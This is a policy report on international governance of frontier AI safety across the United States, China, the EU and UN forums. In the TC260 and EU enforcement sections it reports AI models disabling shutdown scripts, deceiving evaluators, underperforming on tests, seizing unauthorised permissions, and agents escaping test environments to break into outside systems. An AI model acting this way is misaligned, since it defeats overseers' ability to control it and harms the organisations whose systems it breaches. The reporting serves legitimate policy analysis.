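A government can consistently review models at home and reject shared rules abroad. The administration would probably say that it controls its own review. Washington can shorten or abandon the process if it starts to hold American companies back, and it alone decides what counts as dangerous. A global rule would give other governments a say in both decisions. If nobody could check Chinese compliance, the rule might also bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

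That is a reasonable defence of national control, but it does not support the broader claim that safety rules must slow the leader too much. The domestic system also slows the leader. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), from the risk-analysis firm RANE, warned in June that the new limits could slow American innovation and give Chinese competitors a victory. The administration accepted delays for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because it decided that some risks justified them. It can still object to who would write a shared rule and question whether China would obey it, but delay alone is no longer a sufficient objection.

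Chinese models are harder to address because the framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials have considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, or putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist. They have also complained more loudly about distillation.

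Such measures could limit the use of Chinese models in the United States, but they would not stop a criminal group elsewhere from downloading one. Keeping powerful models away from such groups was the purpose Bessent gave for the talks in May. To reduce that risk, the United States needs Chinese developers to test their models before publishing them, and Beijing would presumably want a commitment in return.

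An American negotiator would find it hard to promise that all frontier developers will submit their models for testing. No federal law requires them to, so the promise would depend on the companies' continued consent. The administration could threaten more export controls, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes its interventions as case-by-case and without clear rules. A foreign government could not easily predict the next one or count on it as part of a bargain.

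### Dissent at home

Many American critics want firmer domestic rules, whatever they think of international ones. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president with a record of punishing opponents holds this power alone and uses it in secret. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is suspicious of regulation, but he also condemns what he calls a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

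Conner describes two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. Another bill would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Several senators have also written to the administration asking for details of the framework. The Congressional Research Service describes the basic choice as whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or make some testing compulsory.

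A new Congress takes office in January 2027, after November midterms that The Straits Times called a "humbling" for Trump. Conner argued in August that the new Congress should put frontier AI at the top of its agenda if the old one failed to hold hearings. A testing law, which Trump could veto, would not commit the United States to anything abroad, but it would give negotiators a domestic requirement to offer in exchange for a Chinese one.

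Several AI company leaders went further than most of these proposals in September, when they called for a coordinated slowdown, citing the prospect of AI that improves itself and escapes control. Anthropic wants a shared testing standard for all frontier developers, voluntary at first and later written into law. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic hopes the work could become a "template for effective global coordination".

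A common scale would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon report was. It would also suit Anthropic's business, since the company was preparing to go public and needed to know when the government might step in. OpenAI also dislikes the present system. It cooperated over GPT-5.6 but said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default".

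Opponents of close cooperation with China cite Washington's accusations that China has hacked American infrastructure and copied American models. Because of these accusations, the Asia Society considers cyber operations an especially sensitive subject for the talks. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse might be an easier starting point, since neither government wants third parties to gain such weapons.

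Trump's instincts are close to those of the sceptics. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. Six weeks later, his Treasury secretary said he expected the United States to exchange testing practices with China, which would require sharing at least some of its own.

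## China: talks between states, the United Nations and human control

The Chinese government supports the kind of global rules that Trump rejects. It wants states to negotiate them, mainly at the United Nations, and developing countries to have a say. It has been less specific about what the rules should require of a company with a dangerous model. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wrote in early September that Beijing had yet to publish a clear agenda for its dialogue with the United States, which left Washington to shape many of the proposed topics.

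### Beijing's case

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. According to Geopolitechs' summary, the initiative gives the United Nations the central role and calls for rules based on "broad consensus", so that a small group of countries cannot write them alone. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI, a research and consulting group that specialises in AI safety in China, wrote in its *Special Edition* newsletter that the plan contained detailed safety proposals, but that it remained unclear how China would carry them out.

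Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in July 2026 and devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety. He urged countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

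Those last phrases are aimed at Washington. Chinese officials have seen the United States justify blacklists and export controls on security grounds, and they fear it will use AI safety the same way. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could turn into an attempt to contain China's technological rise. China also restricts American AI on security grounds. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally.

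Few countries have the means to build advanced AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN figures showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. Xi has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Many governments want this kind of help. In consultations before a UN meeting in July, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China can therefore win support for its approach without settling any question about dangerous models.

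### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the members.

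WAICO is not yet fully operational. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first of them to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in developing countries.

China's support for a separate body is in tension with its insistence on the United Nations. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, but WAICO remains outside the UN system. As host, China can expect more influence in WAICO than in the UN, which has 193 member states.

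According to Xiao, some people in Washington see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. Governments do not necessarily have to choose, since Kazakhstan has joined both. WAICO's published aims, to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", are much less specific than a common test or threshold.

### Registration and content rules

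China has required checks on AI services at home for several years. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs a filing and registration system that is the main clearance step for generative AI services. The system requires developers of large language models to carry out security assessments. It applies to services offered to the public, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without going through the system.

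The CAC's main concern has been what these services tell people. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. The Asia Society says his dual role ties AI regulation directly to the control of information. Rules on AI companions issued in 2026 continue this focus on content and add child protection. They ban virtual partners and family members for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

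A content check is a poor substitute for testing for dangerous capabilities. It may catch a chatbot that readily explains how to make a weapon, but a model could give acceptable answers to every political question and still be able to break into a company's network.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for maintaining political stability as well as for preventing technical failure. A negotiator who agrees to cooperate on "AI safety" would need to establish which of these the other side means.

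### Misuse and loss of control

China addresses catastrophic risk mainly through guidance. The central document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted under the CAC's guidance. TC260 published the first version in 2024, the second in 2025 and the current one on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington.

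The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control. TC260 warns that attackers can now launch complex cyber operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. The 2025 version already covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

On loss of control, TC260 describes models that seize permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke into real systems to improve their scores. Western evaluators report some of the same problems. TC260 adds that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its progress outruns their ability to predict and control it.

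TC260 also counts foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. An American official who agreed to use the framework as a basis for talks would have to address that item.

The framework's risk grades differ from the thresholds in American company policies. The 2025 version set five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A less capable model in a power station could therefore rank above a more capable one in a laboratory. This grading makes sense for managing accidents, but is less useful for deciding whether to release a new model, because nobody yet knows who will use it or for what.

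None of this binds companies, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted about the second version, though it added that the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI and has kept its influence through these yearly updates. TC260 calls innovation the first priority.

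Chinese institutions have also disagreed about how urgent loss of control is. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, gave the risk medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. TC260 had addressed the risk in its framework two months earlier, and preventing it is one of the five principles in the current version.

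### Who decides in Beijing

Responsibility for AI is divided among several bodies, and the Asia Society finds that none has both expertise in testing frontier models and authority across the government.

| Body | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates content, algorithms and data, and clears public generative services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs industrial policy and technical standards |
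| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans investment and computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research, and has sent a vice minister to international AI safety meetings |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in AI diplomacy |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Handle cybercrime, network security and intelligence |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links research institutions with foreign AI safety institutes |

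The foreign ministry can negotiate principles but lacks the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to direct the other ministries. He Lifeng, who has led the talks with Bessent, is responsible for finance and trade. The CAC answers to a party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post, so its warnings probably reach the top leaders quickly. An American delegation may therefore never meet the officials whose advice matters most to Xi.

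CnAISDA is the nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI or Britain's AISI, and describes itself as a counterpart to such institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for CAISI.

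The government is trying to build more testing capacity. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The authorities have also begun work on a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the concerns behind it, neither of which is a catastrophic risk. At a UN agency's summit in Geneva in July, CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation tools.

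### What Chinese developers publish

Foreign governments can learn only a limited amount about Chinese models from the companies' own reports. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke wrote in September 2026, citing Concordia AI, that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year. The count most likely comes from Concordia AI's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, which Thorbecke draws on elsewhere in the column and which the organisation's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced on 14 July. If so, "the past year" ended around the middle of 2026, and the figure leaves out anything the companies published afterwards.

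The test is lenient because a company that reported results for one release counts the same as one that reported them every time. Counting individual models gives a much worse result. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

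This second count is harsh on companies because it goes back to a time when few anywhere published such tests, and it gives a model of no particular ability the same weight as a company's best. Companies may also have tested models privately. A negotiator would most need to know what share of recent frontier models had results available before release, which neither count shows.

Independent tests by CAICT have found serious risks in Chinese models, but CAICT has published most of the results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A foreign government could learn from these results that a problem exists, but not which models have it.

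DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, is showing signs of change. It commissioned Concordia AI to test a version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, states that the testers designed and ran the tests themselves, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that payment did not depend on the results. These are good terms for a paid evaluation. But if the "0813" in the name refers to 13 August, the report came out 15 weeks after the version it covers.

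The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, but it also failed xAI of the United States and Mistral of France. Weak safety practice is not limited to China, and Beijing could fairly object to an agreement that treated it as a Chinese problem.

### Chinese experts on the dialogue

Chinese specialists who have written about the talks generally support them but disagree about how much to attempt and who else should take part. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued in May that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective framework. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose view is closer to the official line, wants the two countries to cooperate but warns against a closed club of technological powers that leaves out developing countries.

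Cai would limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and would include exchanges of methods for evaluating models. She insists on reciprocity and, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, argues that China would not accept being "folded passively" into testing or compliance systems that the United States had defined alone. Her position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's wish to spread American practices abroad.

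Xiao's September article is more detailed than her proposals in May. She suggests that the two governments agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A joint technical group would meet regularly to discuss evaluation methods and what developers should test before release. For emergencies, she would start with named contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis channel later. She thinks the main obstacles are political, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

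Zhou Bowen went further at the first meeting of his TC260 working group in March 2026, where he suggested exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His position gives the suggestion more weight than it would have from an academic alone, but the government has not adopted it as a negotiating aim.

The World Internet Conference report, which comes from a similarly semi-official setting, contains some of the most concrete Chinese thinking about thresholds. It was written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, with input from companies including Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, keeping the ability to shut a system down, and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report states that its writers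 speak for no country.

### Is China really after chips?

Some Americans suspect that China wants the talks mainly to loosen controls on advanced chips. China did object to those controls at the Geneva meeting in 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. The pause in restrictions that Xiao requested before talks would have a similar but smaller effect.

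China replies that the controls are the problem. If Washington limits China's computing power in the name of security and then proposes safety rules, Beijing has reason to ask whether the rules serve the same purpose. When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies over the summer, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

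China's behaviour does not fit the simplest version of the accusation, that it wants chips above all. By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, but none had arrived by the time the Fudan researchers wrote, and Trump said that China had chosen not to approve the purchases. The researchers explain that Beijing disliked the conditions, which included testing the chips in the United States, and did not want to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. A government that put chips first would probably have bought them anyway, although China might still hope for better chips or the equipment to make them.

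Neither government mentioned chips in its September announcement of the AI dialogue. The record shows that China brings up chip controls when it discusses AI, but not that it has refused a safety measure until the United States relaxes those controls.

### Open weights and shared thresholds

The other criticism concerns China's many open-weight models. An agreement on thresholds assumes that a developer can act when a model is found to be too dangerous, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing it. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can do neither for the copies that other people hold. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that users of open models may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy.

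This matters more as Chinese models improve. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, down from about 9% in May. A threshold set for today's most capable closed models could soon apply to open ones.

Chinese writers answer that openness has safety benefits too. TC260 points out that outsiders struggle to audit closed models, whose makers set the safety rules alone. Xiao gives the example of an OpenAI agent that, during a test, reportedly got into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Open models also give poorer countries access to AI that no foreign government can switch off. Cai warns against using security as an all-purpose reason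 to restrict them.

These are good arguments for publishing most models, but they do not settle what to do with a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, because its weights cannot be recalled once they are published. Open release and shared thresholds can coexist only if developers test models before publishing them and withhold the weights when the results are bad enough. By SemiAnalysis's count, Chinese companies had published safety results by launch for about one release in a hundred.

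Some Chinese developers have become more cautious. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. The October issue also covered new Chinese export controls on AI and described them as "not the end of open weight". Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it still controls the model, but no Chinese rule yet requires it to keep the weights private if it finds any.

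## The European Union, other governments and the United Nations

Unlike the US federal government and China, the European Union has a law that requires developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic dangers. The law, called the AI Act, applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models for breaking it. The Act's supporters think it could achieve some of what an international agreement would.

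### The European case for binding rules

European officials' main argument is about competition. Brussels has warned that rivalry between companies pushes powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Careful testing can delay a developer by weeks that a rival will use, so a voluntary promise is hardest to keep when competition is fiercest. A law imposes the same testing requirements on both companies. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

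The EU's rules can also spread because of the size of its market. The EU has about 450 million people, and a company that changes its product to sell there often finds it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. It should work fairly well for safety evaluation, because a developer usually tests a model once, before a worldwide release, and a danger found in tests done for the EU also matters in other countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the EU's detailed safety guidance might indicate the norms that would shape expectations worldwide.

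The threat of exclusion from the EU market influences only companies that want to sell in Europe and are free to do so. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026, no European law could make the company sell them in Europe. The EU's leverage is also limited when a company restricts access to a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, but the EU had to negotiate for access first, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

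### What the AI Act and its Code require

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", a category based partly on the amount of computation used in training, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

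The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into procedures. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies in the upper tier. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes what a signatory has to do.

The developer first writes a framework that sorts risks into tiers, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached, and estimates when they will reach it. It must confirm this framework at least two weeks before launch and show an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The developer then evaluates what the model can do and what it tends to do. It must leave a safety margin in case its testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. If the risk is unacceptable,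 the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. After release, it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including some with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. It must also promise not to retaliate against people who test in good faith. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity, and the developer has two days to report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure.

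The Code is far more specific than the American order or China's safety framework, but it leaves the central judgement to developers, who define their own risk tiers and justify the level of risk they accept. The AI Office can challenge their reasoning, but the Code does not set one level of danger at which every company must stop.

Most leading American developers accepted these terms. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company was on the first list, and none of the large Chinese developers is on the Commission's list either. The Act still applies to them, but an order to withdraw an open-weight model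 would not remove the copies that Europeans have already downloaded.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. A company that refuses must still obey the Act, but it has to prove compliance another way and lacks the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

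### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own tests and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, though *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes technical talks with companies as the Commission's first choice.

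In July 2026, an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027. This has caused some confusion, because the delay did not apply to the makers of frontier models. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that it would not directly affect enforcement against them. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole oversight of AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). That would cover an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model.

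The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

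Two of that summer's incidents soon became the main test of the law. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews called this an investigation, but The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before the Commission decides whether to open one.

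The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the break-ins. If they are right, the EU has little power over a model during the period when its developer knows least about it. The AI Office could probably still ask what the incidents reveal about models that the same companies already sell, and its questions suggest it is taking this approach. According to Uuk, by November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

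In an open letter, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge EU leaders to use the Commission's powers to evaluate models, issue fines and remove products. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

That would take more people. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe. The policy group Pour Demain, one of the letter's organisers, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. A few dozen officials can read safety reports from a handful of companies and pursue one or two difficult cases, but they could hardly repeat the companies' tests.

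### What governments without leading laboratories want

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and no market as large as Europe's. They depend on models that foreign companies can change and foreign governments can switch off. The American action against Anthropic in June made this theoretical worry a practical one.

Canada has responded most clearly. Two days after the shutdown, its prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few powerful models. Carney, who used to run the Canadian and British central banks, compared the problem to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Earlier that month, while launching a national AI strategy, he had warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians (AP, 2026). The strategy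 proposes that democracies pool their research, talent, computing power and procurement to create an alternative to the dominant suppliers, according to Newswav's *Canada PM issues warning over AI and lays out strategy*.

After the G7 summit in Évian, France, that June, Canada proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter asks the EU to support. At the summit, leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum where countries could set standards, and Carney likened it to the Financial Stability Board, according to The Logic.

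The Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired, coordinates standards and reviews how well countries apply them, but it cannot bind its members, which include China. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the consensus at Évian as a wish to align standards "between the democracies". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort. An AI board limited to democracies would exclude China, which publishes many of the most capable open models.

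Britain already has much of what other governments want. Its AI Security Institute tests American models before release, with the developers' consent, and has enough skilled staff to use this access. In ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments promised to exchange staff and share computing resources while Canada was still setting up its own institute. But Britain's access to the models depends on American companies and, increasingly, on the US government.

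A coalition of such countries might not simply adopt the European rules. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, promotes the technology and contains no fines. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* places Japan and Canada between the EU's regulation and the American preference for putting innovation first. Both countries could probably agree with the EU more easily on how to test models than on how to penalize developers.

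Even the EU acts partly as a customer worried about losing access to American models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, responded to the June shutdown by saying that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (APA, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026, translated from German). Less than two weeks later the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Many of the group's members want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Some companies have switched to Chinese models or combine them with American ones.

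These wishes can conflict. A government that relies on American models has a reason not to anger Washington with strict rules. Any effective safety threshold would also sometimes take a dangerous model off the market with little warning, which is what Carney complained about in June. Governments could resolve this second conflict by asking for published criteria, advance notice where possible and a way to appeal, rather than guaranteed access.

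Access is also of little use to a government that has nobody to do the testing. The World Internet Conference found that most of the countries it assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. It wants evaluation tools and case studies to be available to more of them.

At an AI safety event in Ottawa, policy specialists argued that middle powers should shape safety rules together, perhaps under Canadian leadership. One participant doubted that Carney would achieve anything by calling alone for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Middle powers have more to offer as a group, since they buy AI services, host data centres and, in the case of the Netherlands and South Korea, make equipment and memory chips that AI companies need. But they have not yet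 agreed on what to demand in return.

### What the international forums can do

Several overlapping forums give these governments a voice. Their powers differ a good deal.

| Forum | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | Collect political promises and launch joint projects | Bind governments or companies |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Publish companies' answers to common questions about how they manage risk | Make companies take part or punish false answers |
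| Council of Europe convention on AI | Create legal duties for states that ratify it | Set tests or danger levels for frontier models |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess evidence on behalf of all member states | Make rules or inspect developers |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring every government into one discussion | Adopt binding rules |

The summits have been most useful for the projects they started. At Bletchley Park in England, 29 governments agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier systems, and 11 jurisdictions agreed to work together on testing new models from eight companies, according to The Logic. China signed the main declaration. The governments also backed a scientific report led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. The report's second edition appeared in 2026.

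Later hosts of the AI summits widened the agenda. Seoul obtained safety commitments from companies in 2024, Paris emphasised investment in 2025, and New Delhi gave more attention to development and access. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The summits have no permanent organisation behind them, so each host decides how much priority to give safety.

The G7 began its work in Hiroshima in 2023, when leaders agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, as Policy Options recounts. The reporting framework lets companies explain publicly how they follow that code. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in their texts at Évian a month later. They adopted nine declarations there, including one on children's online safety. Their discussions of AI also covered supply chains and sharing information about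 incidents.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only binding treaty in the table. The European Parliament approved the EU's entry into it on 11 March 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *Ireland to Host International AI Summit*. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It largely leaves out national security and lets each member decide how to apply its principles to private companies. It may help people whom a public authority's algorithm has treated unfairly, but it will not help anyone find out whether a new model can design a pathogen.

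The UN's scientific panel has 40 members from all regions and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its preliminary report, presented in July 2026, the panel argues that governments need evidence to act but that clear evidence may come too late. It found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared that these would politicise the evidence. Without recommendations, the report is easier for rival governments to accept but also to ignore.

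The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which was open to all 193 UN member states. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for a global system of governance and for guaranteed access for developing countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year term.

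### Everyone, or the two leading powers?

At an off-the-record discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants called the Geneva Dialogue abstract and its next steps unclear, which supports critics of wide forums. Others saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the subject. Participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. A text that all 193 governments can accept is also unlikely to require much of them.

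However, negotiations between only a few parties have not produced much detail either. The US–China agreement of September does not even define an incident. The EU, with 27 members, has written the most detailed rules because it has a parliament, a regulator and courts, and because its members had already agreed to be bound by majority decisions. Authority and willingness seem to matter more than the number of countries negotiating.

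Supporters of wide participation answer that rules written by two powers would lack legitimacy and reach. Their argument about reach is weaker for AI development than for AI use. The United States and China have most of the world's computing power for AI, so rules that both enforced would cover most frontier training. But incidents cross borders, as Virkkunen said of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Uuk. A warning line between Washington and Beijing would not oblige either to alert a third country whose hospitals were under attack. People can also run open-weight models almost anywhere, so stopping misuse of these models requires action by police and hosting companies in many countries.

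Legitimacy is harder to measure. Governments that had no part in making a rule may suspect it protects the leaders' position, and Chinese experts such as Cai Cuihong already warn against a closed club. No such rule exists, so it is unknown whether those governments would refuse to apply one.

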